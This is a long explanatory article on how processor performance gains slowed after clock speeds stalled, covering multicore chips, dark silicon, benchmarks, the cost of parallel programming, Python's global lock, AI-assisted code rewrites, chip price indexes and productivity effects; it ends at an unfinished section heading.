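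On recent servers, the gains from adding cores can shrink quickly. In results published by SPEC, the consortium behind the industry's standard processor tests, a machine with one 192-core AMD chip scored 7.47 on a set of programs run one at a time. A similar machine with two of these chips scored 8.46, or 13% more.

### Getting more from each core

A vector instruction applies one operation to several numbers at once, so the control circuits, which use most of the energy in an ordinary multiplication, run only once for the whole group. Intel had offered short vectors since 1997 and widened them repeatedly after the stall. NHR PerfLab (2023), a German supercomputing group, calculates a core's peak speed by multiplying instructions per cycle, operations per number, vector width (the count of numbers in each vector) and clock speed. For a 2009 Intel server core, that is 2 × 1 × 2 × 2.93 GHz,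 or 11.7 billion operations a second. For a 2017 core, it is 2 × 2 × 8 × 2.0 GHz, or 64 billion, so peak speed rose 5.5-fold even though the clock slowed by about a third.

Few programs get this gain automatically. The Eclectic Light Company's *What changed CPU performance from the Macintosh 128K to the M3?* (2024) reports a test with small matrices on an Intel-based iMac Pro. Conventional code did 62,800 matrix multiplications a second, and Apple's tuned library did 4.1 million, 65 times as many. That processor handles at most 16 numbers of this size per vector instruction, so the library must use other improvements too. Code that makes a different decision for each item, as a compiler does, gets little from vectors.

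Larger caches, by contrast, required nothing from programmers. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) models a 2008 Intel processor that takes 3 cycles to get a number from its nearest cache, 20 from the next, and 426 from main memory. By another rule of thumb, quadrupling a cache's size halves the number of trips to memory. If 2% of requests go to memory, the trips add an average of 8.5 cycles per request, and quadrupling the cache reduces this to about 4.3. Last-level caches grew from hundreds of kilobytes to tens of megabytes, and on some chips they take up half the area.

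Designers also made cores do more in each cycle. On adjusted SPEC scores from *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing on Programming, 2012), a 1.87 GHz Core 2 Duo was 41% faster than a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4, so it did about 2.4 times as much work per cycle. Further gains came from extra arithmetic units, memory controllers on the chip and better prediction of which way a program would branch. Such gains become harder to find, as branch prediction shows. Hennessy gives the example of a processor that works on 60 instructions at once and has to predict about 15 branches ahead. To get all 15 right nine times out of ten, it must get each one right more than 99% of the time.

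Short bursts of higher clock speed help the parts of a program that cannot run in parallel. Modern processors adjust the voltage and clock of each core separately, and their on-chip regulators can change the voltage in less than 100 nanoseconds. When most cores are idle, a busy one can use some of the power they would otherwise need. Hennessy cites a 24-core Intel server chip that runs at 2.2 GHz within a 165-watt limit but can run one core at 3.4 GHz. Running all 24 at that speed would take 255 watts.

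Other chips mix large, fast cores with small, energy-efficient ones, mainly to extend battery life. The operating system can assign urgent work to a large core and background work to a small one. On early versions of these chips, it could not detect which kind of core it was using, because the hardware chose the core based on the requested clock speed. Newer versions of Linux detect every core and account for its capabilities. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that even with flexible mixes of core sizes, parallel programs would run at most about 10% faster than on identical cores.

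### Dark silicon

Dark silicon is the part of a chip that must stay unpowered at any given moment to keep the chip within its power limit. *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* (Hardavellas, 2012) attributes dark silicon to transistor counts growing tenfold in a decade while supply voltage fell by only 30%, a drop that roughly halves the energy of each switching event.

In 2011, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried to forecast how far extra cores could take the industry. They combined three models:

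- The transistor model projected speed and power at each node from 45 nm to 8 nm. The optimistic version followed the industry's official roadmap, with clock speed rising 31% and power falling 35% per node. The conservative version drew on estimates by Intel's Shekhar Borkar and used 6% and 23%.
- For the core model, the researchers collected data on 152 processors and fitted curves to the best 45 nm designs. The curves give the least power and area that a core of a given speed needs.
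- The application model covered 12 programs, between 75% and 99.99% parallel. It extended Amdahl's law to include time spent waiting for memory.

For each program, the researchers then searched about 800 chip designs for the fastest one that fit within 111 square millimetres and 125 watts, the area and power of the cores in a four-core Intel chip from 2008.

In one of the researchers' examples, power replaced area as the limit on the number of cores. At 45 nm, one Intel core took up 22.3 square millimetres and used 15.6 watts, so a designer adding such cores would run out of area before power. Under the optimistic projection for 8 nm, the core would shrink to 0.71 square millimetres and use 1.88 watts. About 156 would fit, but there would be power for only 67, leaving 57% of the area dark. The same projection put this core's clock speed at 11.8 GHz, and the researchers noted a consensus that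 such efficiency was unlikely.

Under the optimistic projection, the best chips at 8 nm would be 7.9 times as fast as the 2008 chip, averaged across all the programs. Under the conservative one, they would be 3.7 times as fast. Doubling speed at each of the five nodes would make them 32 times as fast, which is about four times the optimistic figure and nearly nine times the conservative one. The paper's "nearly 24-fold gap" is the difference between 32 and 7.9, not their ratio. Even under the optimistic projection, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm.

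Parts of the chip stayed dark partly because power was limited and partly because software had little use for them. When the researchers raised the limit to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still gained no more than tenfold, because they were not parallel enough. In a later version, *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2013) calculate that the ideal 8 nm chip would have 442 cores, but that 35 cores would achieve 90% of its speedup.

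*AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) argues that the 2011 paper confuses physical limits with those of Amdahl's law and gives up on parallel computing too early, since deep learning offers plenty of parallel work. The first charge is unfair, because Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues varied power and parallelism separately. The second has more merit. In their own test of ray tracing, a graphics task that splits very well into parallel work, the ideal chip had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark. Their averages cover 12 programs, none of which was a large neural network.

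The conservative model implied that a 3.2 GHz core would reach about 4.3 GHz at 8 nm, and the optimistic one more than 12 GHz. Intel's leading desktop chip of 2024, the Core Ultra 9 285K, peaks at 5.7 GHz, much closer to the conservative forecast.

Power did limit how much of a chip could run at full speed, although nobody sells chips with half the area permanently switched off. Hennessy's 24-core Intel chip, made on a 14 nm process, has enough power to run only about 15 or 16 cores at 3.4 GHz, as if a third of them were dark. That share falls between the forecasts for 22 nm and 8 nm. Intel let all 24 cores run more slowly instead. Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar had argued for avoiding dark cores in a 2011 reply, *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*. On other chips, designers filled the space with circuits that sit idle most of the time. Apple's A17 Pro phone chip of 2023,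 for example, has separate units for processing photos, encoding video and running neural networks.

The study's warning that the multicore era might end by 2014 was wrong for servers. AMD's 192-core chip of 2024 runs at 2.25 GHz and uses about 500 watts. AMD was able to add so many cores partly because it did not keep to the fixed power limit the study assumed. It also had customers with thousands of separate requests to process, which the study did not model. The warning was closer to the truth for desktops, where most people run a few programs at a time and six cores were still typical in 2018.

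### What the benchmarks show

The usual measure of a processor's speed on ordinary software is SPEC's integer benchmark, which times real programs such as a compiler and a chess engine. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the opening chapter of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, combines successive versions of the benchmark into one long series.

| Period | Growth in performance per year | Time to double |
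|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years |
| After 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Preshing on Programming found nearly the same slowdown in a separate analysis. Gains fell from 28-fold between 1996 and 2004 (52% a year) to 4.6-fold over the next eight years (21% a year).

The 3.5% figure is a poor guide to later growth because it covers only a few years, during which Intel was stuck on one process node. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) puts growth at 10.5% a year on the version of the test introduced in 2017. The methods differ, since the textbook uses the highest score each year and The Shape of Code fits a trend through many machines, but results from another benchmark, Geekbench 6, also show faster growth. Notebookcheck reports that the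 single-core Geekbench 6 scores of Intel's leading desktop chips rose 111% between 2016 and 2024, or about 10% a year, and AMD's rose 195%, or about 14%. Intel's clock speed rose 30% over the period and its work per cycle rose 63%, so design improvements contributed more than faster clocks.

SPEC scores can also overstate the progress of a single core. Since 2007, the fastest results have come from compilers that automatically split parts of a program across several cores. Danowitz and colleagues found that the score on one test program, Libquantum, rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because better compilers optimised a single loop. The integer score of that period is a geometric mean of 12 programs, so this loop alone could raise it by 27%. SPEC (2026) has since put more parallel programs into its speed tests, so the newest scores measure single-core performance even less directly.

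The tests leave out much of what a multicore chip can do. A score for running one program at a time doesn't measure how many separate requests a server can handle, and SPEC has another test for that. An integer score is also a poor measure of vector arithmetic performance.

### How much of the lost speed came back

If single-program performance had kept growing by 52% a year, it would have risen about 28-fold from 2003 to 2011. It actually rose about fivefold, and by 2015 it was at least 18-fold below that trend. Clock speeds fell even further behind. In conference slides, Thompson (2020) extends their earlier trend to about 270 GHz in 2018, when an actual chip had six cores at 4 GHz. Even a program that used all six cores perfectly would have had 24 billion cycles a second, less than a tenth of the projected rate, although each cycle did more work than in 2002.

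But the 52% rate is a harsh standard. It depended on Dennard scaling and on chips that grew steadily hotter, so designers could not have kept it up by working harder. They did keep pace with the pre-1986 rate of 22% a year until 2011, then fell behind it.

How much these responses helped also depended heavily on the program. A program that runs strictly in order benefited from bigger caches, short bursts of higher clock speed and more work per cycle, which together have lately improved performance by 10 to 14% a year. A program that is 90% parallel could also gain from extra cores, but most of that gain came from the first eight. Servers that handle many independent requests did much better, since they could use nearly every core manufacturers added, as long as memory kept up.

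Dense arithmetic on large blocks of numbers gained the most. The Intel server chips in NHR PerfLab's comparison had four cores in 2009 and 20 in 2017. With more cores and wider vectors, the whole chip's peak speed rose from 47 billion to 1,280 billion operations a second, a 27-fold gain in eight and a half years. That is nearly 50% a year, close to the rate at which ordinary programs had sped up before the stall. Real programs approach this theoretical peak speed only when they reuse each number many times before fetching another, as they can in matrix multiplication, the main work of a neural network.

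## What it cost to make software run in parallel

In his 2004 essay, Sutter called the speed that existing programs gained from each new processor a "free lunch". Faster clocks, more work per cycle and larger caches all speed up a program that does one thing at a time, so developers had not needed to change their code. Extra cores speed up a program only if a developer divides its work among them. Sutter expected larger caches to be the only one of the older sources of speed that would keep helping most existing programs. Intel was already talking about 100-core chips, and a program whose work had not been divided could use at most a hundredth of such a chip's processing power.

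Two cores at 3 GHz aren't equivalent to one core at 6 GHz. Sutter speculated that many buyers of dual-core PCs would still notice an improvement, because the second core could run the adware and spyware that had been slowing down the first.

### Where the earlier gains went

Developers could respond to the stall by dividing their programs among cores or by removing waste, of which there was plenty. In *Spending Moore's Dividend* (2009), Larus, a Microsoft researcher, tried to work out how developers had used thirty years of faster hardware. He relied on examples because nobody had measured this systematically.

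The Windows print spooler, which queues documents for the printer, had changed little in design since Windows 95, so Larus asked why it did not run 50 times faster on the computers of 2008. A colleague estimated that new features, mainly for security and notifications, had slowed it by a factor of 1.5 to 4, and extra work in printer drivers by a factor of 2, for a combined slowdown of 3 to 8 times. The image of a page had also grown from 1 MB to 96 MB, because printers now printed twice as many dots in each direction and used 24 bits for each dot instead of one.

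Other hardware gains went toward making programmers' work easier. In Larus's test, showing the words "Hello World" in a pop-up window took 21 to 31 times as much computation as printing them as plain text. In a sample business application from IBM, converting one date from one format to another involved 268 calls to other pieces of code. Larus did not regard this as a mistake, because ready-made components and higher-level languages made it possible to write much larger programs, and hardware gains had far exceeded the extra computation they required. But developers had also stopped tuning programs that ran acceptably, and he thought such a program might use twice the resources it needed.

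### Why parallel code is hard to get right

A parallel program consists of threads, sequences of instructions that can run on different cores while sharing the same memory. Suppose a bank account holds £100 and two threads add deposits of £10 and £20 at the same moment. Each thread reads the balance, adds its deposit and writes back the result. If both read £100 before either writes, one writes £110 and the other £120. The later result replaces the earlier one, so the account holds £110 or £120 instead of £130. Programmers call this error a data race.

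The two threads' six steps can interleave in 20 orders. Only the two orders in which one thread finishes before the other starts give the right balance. Yet the program will usually work, because the steps take billionths of a second and the threads rarely overlap. It may pass every test and lose a deposit a year later. Sutter had come across many teams whose programs passed heavy testing and ran perfectly for many customers, until one customer installed a machine with several processors. Threads that had been taking turns on one processor now ran at the same time and corrupted the data.

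The standard remedy is a lock, which a thread must acquire before it touches the shared data and release afterwards. The second depositor then waits until the first has finished. *Software and the Concurrency Revolution* (Sutter and Larus, 2005) explains why locks cause new problems. One thread might move money from account A to account B while another moves money from B to A. If the first locks A and the second locks B, each waits forever for the account the other has locked, which is called a deadlock.

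Programmers can prevent this deadlock by always locking the account with the lower number first. But all code that uses the accounts has to follow this rule, and large programs combine libraries from many teams that cannot see one another's locks. Two pieces of code that are each correct can therefore deadlock when combined.

Programmers can also easily lock too little or too much. If a transfer locks each account separately, another thread can read both accounts after the credit and before the debit, and count the same money twice. If one lock protects the whole bank, the balances will always be right, but the threads will have to wait for one another and the program will run no faster than before.

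Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, have not solved the problem of making software run in parallel. A compiler can split a program into parallel parts only if it can determine that the parts don't interfere with each other. Sutter and Larus report that this was hard even in simple languages such as Fortran and much harder in C, where a program can refer to the same memory in many ways. Often there was also little work that could run in parallel, because the programmer had chosen a method in which each step depends on the one before.

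A program that adds up a million numbers usually keeps a running total, so each of its 999,999 additions has to wait for the one before. A parallel program adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. It does just as many additions but finishes in 20 rounds if it has enough cores. In a 2009 conference talk, Guy Steele, a language designer at Sun, argued that programmers should split up work this way instead of keeping running totals, and that fifty years of programming tricks had become "the wrong way to think".

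### What programmers got for the effort

Work that already came in separate pieces was easy to run in parallel. A web server runs the same code for thousands of visitors who hardly affect one another, and a database handles the few things they share. Sutter and Larus considered parallelism a largely "solved problem" for such programs, although making them work at large scale could still take a huge effort. Larus expected each new generation of multicore chips to halve the number of machines needed for a fixed amount of server work.

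Small programs can have this structure too. *The Fifth Kind of Optimisation* (Tratt, 2025) describes software that took 0.6 seconds to rebuild a website, long enough that Tratt could reload a page and still see the old version. No single part of the program stood out as slow, but the pages did not depend on one another, so he used several threads to process them at once, which usefully shortened the wait.

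Desktop programs were harder to run in parallel because they typically do a fairly small job for one user and their parts share data in irregular ways. In *Evolution of Thread-Level Parallelism in Desktop Applications*, Blake, Dreslinski and colleagues (2010) measured how many cores a wide range of Windows and Mac programs kept busy. Five years after the first dual-core PCs, two or three cores were more than enough for most programs, though some specialised ones could use eight. A similar study ten years earlier had found two cores sufficient, so the number of cores that typical desktop software could use had grown by about one in a decade.

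In a 2009 talk on the future of graphics chips, Tim Sweeney, the founder of the games company Epic, compared the cost of writing the same algorithm for different kinds of hardware. A version for several cores cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, a version for the PlayStation 3's unusual Cell processor five times as much, and a version for a GPU at least ten times as much. He thought that anything above twice the ordinary cost was uneconomic for most software companies. These were one developer's round numbers, from a time when CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, was only two years old, but they help explain why so many companies adapted their programs to a few cores and went no further.

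The companies that did more usually had a demanding task and a lot to gain. DreamWorks Animation built a parallel engine for Premo, its new character-animation program, so that animators could see a detailed character move as they posed it. The studio first used Premo on *How to Train Your Dragon 2*, which came out in 2014, nine years after dual-core PCs went on sale.

Parallel versions could also be much longer. The software developer Tim Bray challenged programmers to speed up a short program that analysed a web server's records. His post *WF All Done* (2011) quotes one programmer's report that a parallel version had 17 times as many lines as the original and ran 479 times as fast. The original was in Ruby, a slow language, so part of the speedup probably came from switching languages.

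Parallel software may need to be rewritten more than once. Larus cites Kathy Yelick, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who said that in scientific computing each tenfold increase in parallelism had required a major redesign of the code. Larus expected multicore programs to need one rewrite as chips went from 8 cores to 16 and another, six years later, as they went from 64 to 128. Desktop developers mostly avoided the second rewrite because desktop chips gained cores slowly, but owners of big server programs did not. Larus warned that programs whose developers stopped rewriting them would be "performance dead ends".

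### Python's global lock

Researchers write much of their AI software in Python, which took about twenty years to adapt to multicore processors. Its standard version has a global interpreter lock, which allows only one thread at a time to run Python code. On an eight-core machine, a Python program with eight threads may therefore run no faster than one with a single thread.

The lock protects Python's memory management. Every object in a program, whether a number or a long list, has a count of how many places refer to it. When the count reaches zero, Python reclaims the object's memory. If two threads change a count at once, one change can disappear, as the £10 deposit did, and Python may then delete an object that the program still needs. One big lock prevents this with little overhead, and it barely slowed programs on the single-core computers of the 1990s.

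In the 1990s, Python developer Greg Stein replaced Python's global interpreter lock with many small locks. Threads could then run in parallel, but ordinary programs ran about half as fast, because Python constantly updates its count of the references to each object and now had to protect each update. In 2007 Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, wrote that he would accept a version without the global lock only if it did not slow down single-threaded programs. Larry Hastings tried again from about 2016, in a project he called the Gilectomy, and ran into the same problem.

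Programmers could get around the lock by running several copies of Python at once, but this meant copying data between them. They could also hand heavy calculations to libraries written in faster languages, which can release the lock while they run. This works well for the matrix multiplication in neural networks but helps less with the Python code that prepares data and coordinates the chips. PEP 703, Sam Gross's 2023 proposal to make the lock optional, quotes a DeepMind researcher who wanted to run 50 to 100 threads in a program but often found that the lock became the bottleneck with fewer than ten.

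Gross, then an engineer at Meta, reduced the time it took to protect the counts. Most objects are used only by the thread that created them, so that thread keeps its own count and updates it with ordinary, fast instructions. Other threads share a second count, which they update with slower instructions that no other core can interrupt. Meta offered three engineer-years of work if Python's governing council approved the plan, which it did in October 2023.

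Python 3.13 (2024) included the first official version without the lock, as an experimental option. It ran single-threaded code about 40% slower. In Python 3.14 (October 2025), the slowdown fell to roughly 5 to 10%, and the developers made the option officially supported but kept the lock in the default version.

A program can easily make up for a 10% slowdown on a machine with many cores. With eight cores, by Amdahl's law, it runs faster overall if a little over a tenth of its work can run in parallel. But many Python programs have no work that can run in parallel, so they would only become slower. Older libraries are another obstacle, because many rely on the lock for safety. Python turns the lock back on when a program loads a library written in C that isn't marked as able to run without it.

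### A 63,000-fold speedup

The 63,000-fold speedup of matrix multiplication on Hennessy's chart comes from *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020) by Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues. It combines four changes to a Python program. Rewriting the program in C, a language closer to the hardware, makes it 50 times as fast. Using all 18 cores makes it another 7 times as fast, arranging the data to suit the caches another 20 times, and using vector instructions another 9 times.

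*Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk* (Schardl, 2024), by one of the paper's co-authors, presents a more detailed version of the example. It multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, also on 18 cores. The steps come in a different order, and the total speedup is about 53,000 times.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | × 8.8 |
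| C | 1,156 | × 2.1 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | × 6.5 |
| Compiler told to optimise | 55 | × 3.3 |
| All 18 cores | 3.0 | × 18 |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.3 | × 2.3 |
| Vector instructions added by the compiler | 0.70 | × 1.9 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | × 1.8 |

A programmer can nest the program's three loops in any order without changing the arithmetic or the answer, but the order affects how long the program takes. Memory delivers numbers in groups of eight neighbours. A program that moves along a row uses all eight, while one that moves down a column uses one and may have to fetch the rest again later. The best order took 178 seconds and the worst 3,057, about 17 times as long.

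Dividing the matrices into blocks further reduces the number of memory accesses. To calculate one row of the result, which has 4,096 numbers, the program accesses memory 16.8 million times. A square block of 64 by 64 also has 4,096 numbers but needs only about 528,000 accesses, because the program uses each number it fetches to calculate many results.

To use all 18 cores, Schardl changed a single word in the C program. The measured speedup was 17.97, from which one can work out how much of the program ran in parallel. Solving Amdahl's law for the parallel share gives

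p = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/n)

where S is the speedup and n the number of cores. With S = 17.97 and n = 18, p is 99.99%. In Hennessy's chart the same number of cores gave a speedup of only 7, which implies a share of 91%, although the task was the same. The likely reason is that the original version added the cores before it improved the use of memory, so they spent much of their time waiting for data. A parallel share worked out in this way therefore reflects the code and the memory system as well as the task.

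The 18 cores account for a surprisingly small part of the 53,000-fold speedup. Dividing by 18 leaves a gain of nearly 3,000-fold, which comes from a faster language, better use of memory and vector instructions. A programmer could have had much of that gain on a single core, before or after 2004.

Few programs have as much to gain as matrix multiplication in Python. The calculation is perfectly regular and uses each number thousands of times, and Python is an especially bad starting point. In *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), a developer of PyPy, a faster version of Python, calls the language "completely unsuited" to the problem and expects exaggerated results. Schardl warns that code is rarely this easy to divide among cores. Most people who multiply matrices also don't need to do this work themselves, because Intel's ready-made library took 0.41 seconds, almost the same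 as his best version.

These gains are also limited. Schardl's final program reaches 42% of the machine's theoretical peak, so perfect code could run at most 2.4 times as fast. Leiserson and colleagues expected improvements from software to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. They saw the most promise in big components of computer systems. A company that controls a large body of code can rearrange all of it at once and make everyone follow the same locking rules, which the author of a small library cannot do.

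### AI agents and the cost of rewriting

Rewriting software became much cheaper in 2026. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, his program for running JavaScript outside web browsers, from the language Zig into Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot coding assistant as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work, with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000, or some 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

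Neither figure is the cost of parallelisation. A sequential program will still be sequential after an agent has translated it into another language. Rust does make it safer to then parallelise the program, because its compiler normally rejects code in which two threads could change the same data at once. This would catch the bug that lost the deposit. But Rust does not prevent deadlocks, or stop an audit from counting money twice halfway through a transfer.

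Parallel rewrites are also harder to check. An agent porting a program can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but a parallel program can give the right result a thousand times and still fail when its threads interleave differently. Schardl's course uses an automatic tool that is guaranteed to find data races in certain kinds of program, though only for the inputs the programmer tries. With such a tool, an agent could test many ways of dividing the work, which a human team would seldom have time to do.

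More direct evidence comes from code for AI chips, where the work is already parallel and the difficulty is arranging it well. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests many versions of a program, had found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training its Gemini models. That operation became 23% faster, and the whole training run took 1% less time. By Amdahl's reasoning, the operation must have taken only about 5% of the original training time. The saving in labour was larger, since DeepMind said such tuning had taken experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments.

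If agents bring similar savings to other software, many programs that were too expensive to adapt could become worth adapting. Sweeney estimated that a GPU version cost ten times as much as ordinary code, and that companies could afford about twice the cost of ordinary code. An agent that cut the cost of the GPU version by four-fifths would bring it within that limit, if the program had enough parallel work to keep a GPU busy.

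## Effects on prices, chipmakers and productivity

After 2004, new processors sped up existing software less than earlier generations had. Buyers could still get more for their money if prices fell fast enough, but economists disagree about whether prices fell that fast.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of processor prices, which estimates what a processor of unchanged quality would cost, fell by 48% a year in 2000–04, 26% in 2004–09 and 6% in 2009–13, according to *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017). When prices fall by 48%, the same money buys 1.92 times as much a year later (1 / 0.52), a gain of 92%. A 6% fall is a gain of only about 6%. Thompson and Spanuth treat the 48% itself as the gain in performance per dollar, which understates the gains before the stall.

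### Why the official index may have missed better chips

At the time, the Bureau used a matched-model index, which compares each chip's price with its price a period earlier. This works if the seller cuts the prices of old chips when better ones come out. Intel did so for every desktop processor it launched in 2000 and 2001, usually several times. But Byrne and colleagues found that only about 60% of the chips introduced in 2004–09, and about 20% of those introduced in 2010–12, became cheaper within a year.

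*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives an example of how unchanging chip prices affect a price index. Intel introduced the i5-6400 processor at $182 in 2015 and replaced it in 2017 with the i5-7400 at the same price. The new chip had the same number of cores, the same cache and the same power rating, but its base clock was 11% faster, at 3.0 GHz instead of 2.7 GHz. Neither chip's price changed while it was on sale, so a strict matched-model index would show no improvement.

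A hedonic index avoids this problem by estimating how price depends on quality across many chips at once. Byrne and colleagues fitted an equation to each pair of neighbouring years:

log price = a + b × log performance + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

The constant a sets the general price level, b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip, and d is the change in price that performance does not explain. For 2009 to 2010, d was −0.438. Since e^−0.438 is 0.645, a chip of a given performance became about 35% cheaper.

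They measured performance with SPEC's speed tests and used only the prices from each chip's first year on sale. They distrusted later list prices because Intel might have been giving large customers unpublished discounts on older chips, or selling few of those chips. They also tried using all the prices, and replacing the test scores with technical features such as clock speed, number of cores and cache size. The table gives the average change in price per year.

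| Method | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Speed scores, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Speed scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Technical features, all prices | −41% | −25% | −12% |

All five methods give similar results for 2000–04. In the last period, the results depend mostly on how quality is defined and less on which prices are used. Byrne and colleagues prefer the second row, which shows no slowdown. They argue that buyers care about how fast programs run, and that an equation based on technical features gives too much weight to clock speed, the one feature that had stopped improving.

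### Flamm's case for a real slowdown

Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, found instead that the decline in chip prices had slowed. He built a price index from the technical features and list prices of Intel's desktop chips, both new and older. The index fell by about 50% a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004, then by only 10% a year until early 2006. Over the next three years, as Intel replaced the Pentium 4 with the Core 2 Duo and its successors, it fell by 35% a year. The rate then dropped to 13%, and from late 2010 to mid-2014 it was under 4%. It seems that the stall in clock speeds slowed the price declines, multicore chips sped them up again for a while, and the lasting slowdown began around 2010.

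Flamm also looked for the hidden discounts. If Intel had begun discounting ageing chips more heavily after 2006, their retail prices should have dropped further below the list price as they got older. He found no such change in data on 163 processors sold by online shops between 2000 and 2010. Byrne and colleagues reply that Intel could have given big computer makers discounts that never reached the retail market. This is possible but hard to test.

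The Bureau's economists then tested the speed scores. *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors* (Sawyer and So, 2018) first reproduced the disputed result, a 45% yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices for 2009–13. With SPEC's rate score, which measures how much work a chip does when it runs several copies of a program at once, the fall was 30%. With nine measures of quality together, it was 9%. Sawyer and So also tried all 512 possible combinations of the nine measures. The average fall was 14%, and the speed score alone gave the largest.

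Three chips discussed in the paper had speed scores between 71 and 73, but they had two, four and eight cores and cost $117, $339 and $999. An equation that uses only the speed score treats them as equally good.

The speed score also magnifies improvements. In 2009–13, b was about 2.6, so a chip that scored 10% higher typically cost about 28% more, probably in part because faster chips also tended to have more cores and cache. If Intel made every chip 10% faster without changing prices, performance per dollar would rise by 10%, but the equation would give a 22% fall in price (1.1^−2.6 = 0.78). In 2000–03, when b was about 1.1, it would have given a 10% fall. The 22% figure may be a fair estimate of what buyers would have paid for the improvement, but it does not measure performance per dollar.

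The result for 2009–13 also depends heavily on one unusual year. The equation gives a 64% fall between 2010 and 2011, while the other three comparisons show an average fall of 32%.

A simpler check, which doesn't need the equations, is to compare the speed of chips sold at similar prices. Adams and Sawyer report average scores for Intel chips in fixed price bands on PassMark, another set of speed tests. Between early 2009 and late 2019, the average for chips costing $200 to $299 rose from 3,484 to 11,221, or 11.5% a year. That is equivalent to prices falling about 10% a year. Chips costing $300 to $399 improved at almost the same rate. This period is longer than the disputed one, but a 10% fall is far closer to Sawyer and So's results than to a 42% fall.

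Byrne and colleagues noticed another problem with their result. If processors had become so much cheaper, computers should have too, but the official price index for computers was falling slowly by historical standards. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* quotes them calling this a new puzzle and suggesting that the computer index might also be wrong.

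The official index probably exaggerated the slowdown, but most of the slowdown was real. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since dropped the method that Byrne and colleagues criticised, but it has not adopted their alternative. Its index for desktop processors now uses a hedonic equation, which estimates price from a performance score and several technical features. The Bureau plans to re-estimate the equation every quarter.

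Weaker competition may also have slowed the fall in prices. Flamm notes that Intel began a determined effort to raise its profit margins around 2010, when its main rival, AMD, had become a much weaker competitor. The difficulty of making better chips and the lack of an alternative to Intel may both help explain why some buyers got little more for $300 in 2013 than in 2010.

### Did the stall make firms less productive?

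Neil Thompson, Spanuth's co-author, tried to measure how the switch to multicore chips affected the firms that used them. He relied on the switch having come as a surprise in 2004. Because Intel had been promising 10 GHz processors, few firms can have chosen their software with multicore chips in mind. Simply comparing firms that spend a lot on computers with firms that spend little would not have isolated the effect, because well-managed firms may both buy more computers and be more productive for other reasons.

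To measure each firm's exposure to the change, he combined detailed records of the software that Swedish firms used with a survey in which computer scientists judged how well software could divide its work among cores. He then compared the productivity of firms with more and less parallel software from 2001 to 2007, before and after dual-core PCs arrived in 2005. If the two groups had been growing at similar rates and diverged only after the switch, the new chips would be a plausible cause. To rule out long-running trends in particular industries, he added a placebo test, which looks for the same effect where the new chips could not have produced it.

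*The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2023) reports that firms whose software was ill-suited to multicore chips were "much less advantaged" by later hardware improvements.

The measure of exposure is the weakest part of the study. It depends on which computer scientists answered the survey and how well they knew ordinary business software. It also averages a firm's programs without weighting them, so a program that staff rarely open counts as much as the one that runs the factory. Errors of this kind would usually hide a real effect, but they could create a false one if, for example, technically advanced firms had higher scores and were growing faster anyway. The placebo test reduces that concern.

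The period studied after multicore chips arrived was also short. A firm that replaced its PCs every four years would have replaced only about two-thirds of them between spring 2005 and the end of 2007, and many of the early replacements would still have had one core. Thompson may therefore have measured only the beginning of a larger effect. The study also compares firms only with one another, so it can show that some gained more than others from multicore chips, but not how much all of them lost when clock speeds stopped rising.

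Information technology's contribution to productivity growth across the US economy fell sharply at about the same time. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* that it added 1.50 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1995–2004 but only 0.64 in 2004–12, slightly less than the 0.77 it added in 1974–95. Total growth in output per hour roughly halved, from 3.06% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.56% in 2004–12.

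Information technology, including software and communication equipment, thus accounts for 0.86 of the 1.50 points lost. Chip production and the production and use of computer hardware account for 0.62 points, or about two-fifths of the total. Even this overstates the stall's effect, because the late 1990s were an exceptional boom in computer investment and the later period includes the financial crisis. Efficiency gains in the rest of the economy also fell by 0.84 points. The stall may have contributed to that, but the calculation can't separate its effect from those of other changes.

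The dispute over prices also affects these estimates, because economists use price indexes to calculate how much computing equipment firms have bought and how fast chipmaking has improved. Byrne and colleagues used a Federal Reserve index in which processor prices fell faster than in the official one. Had they used the official index, chipmaking's own contribution would have dropped further.

### Longer-lived PCs and fewer chipmakers

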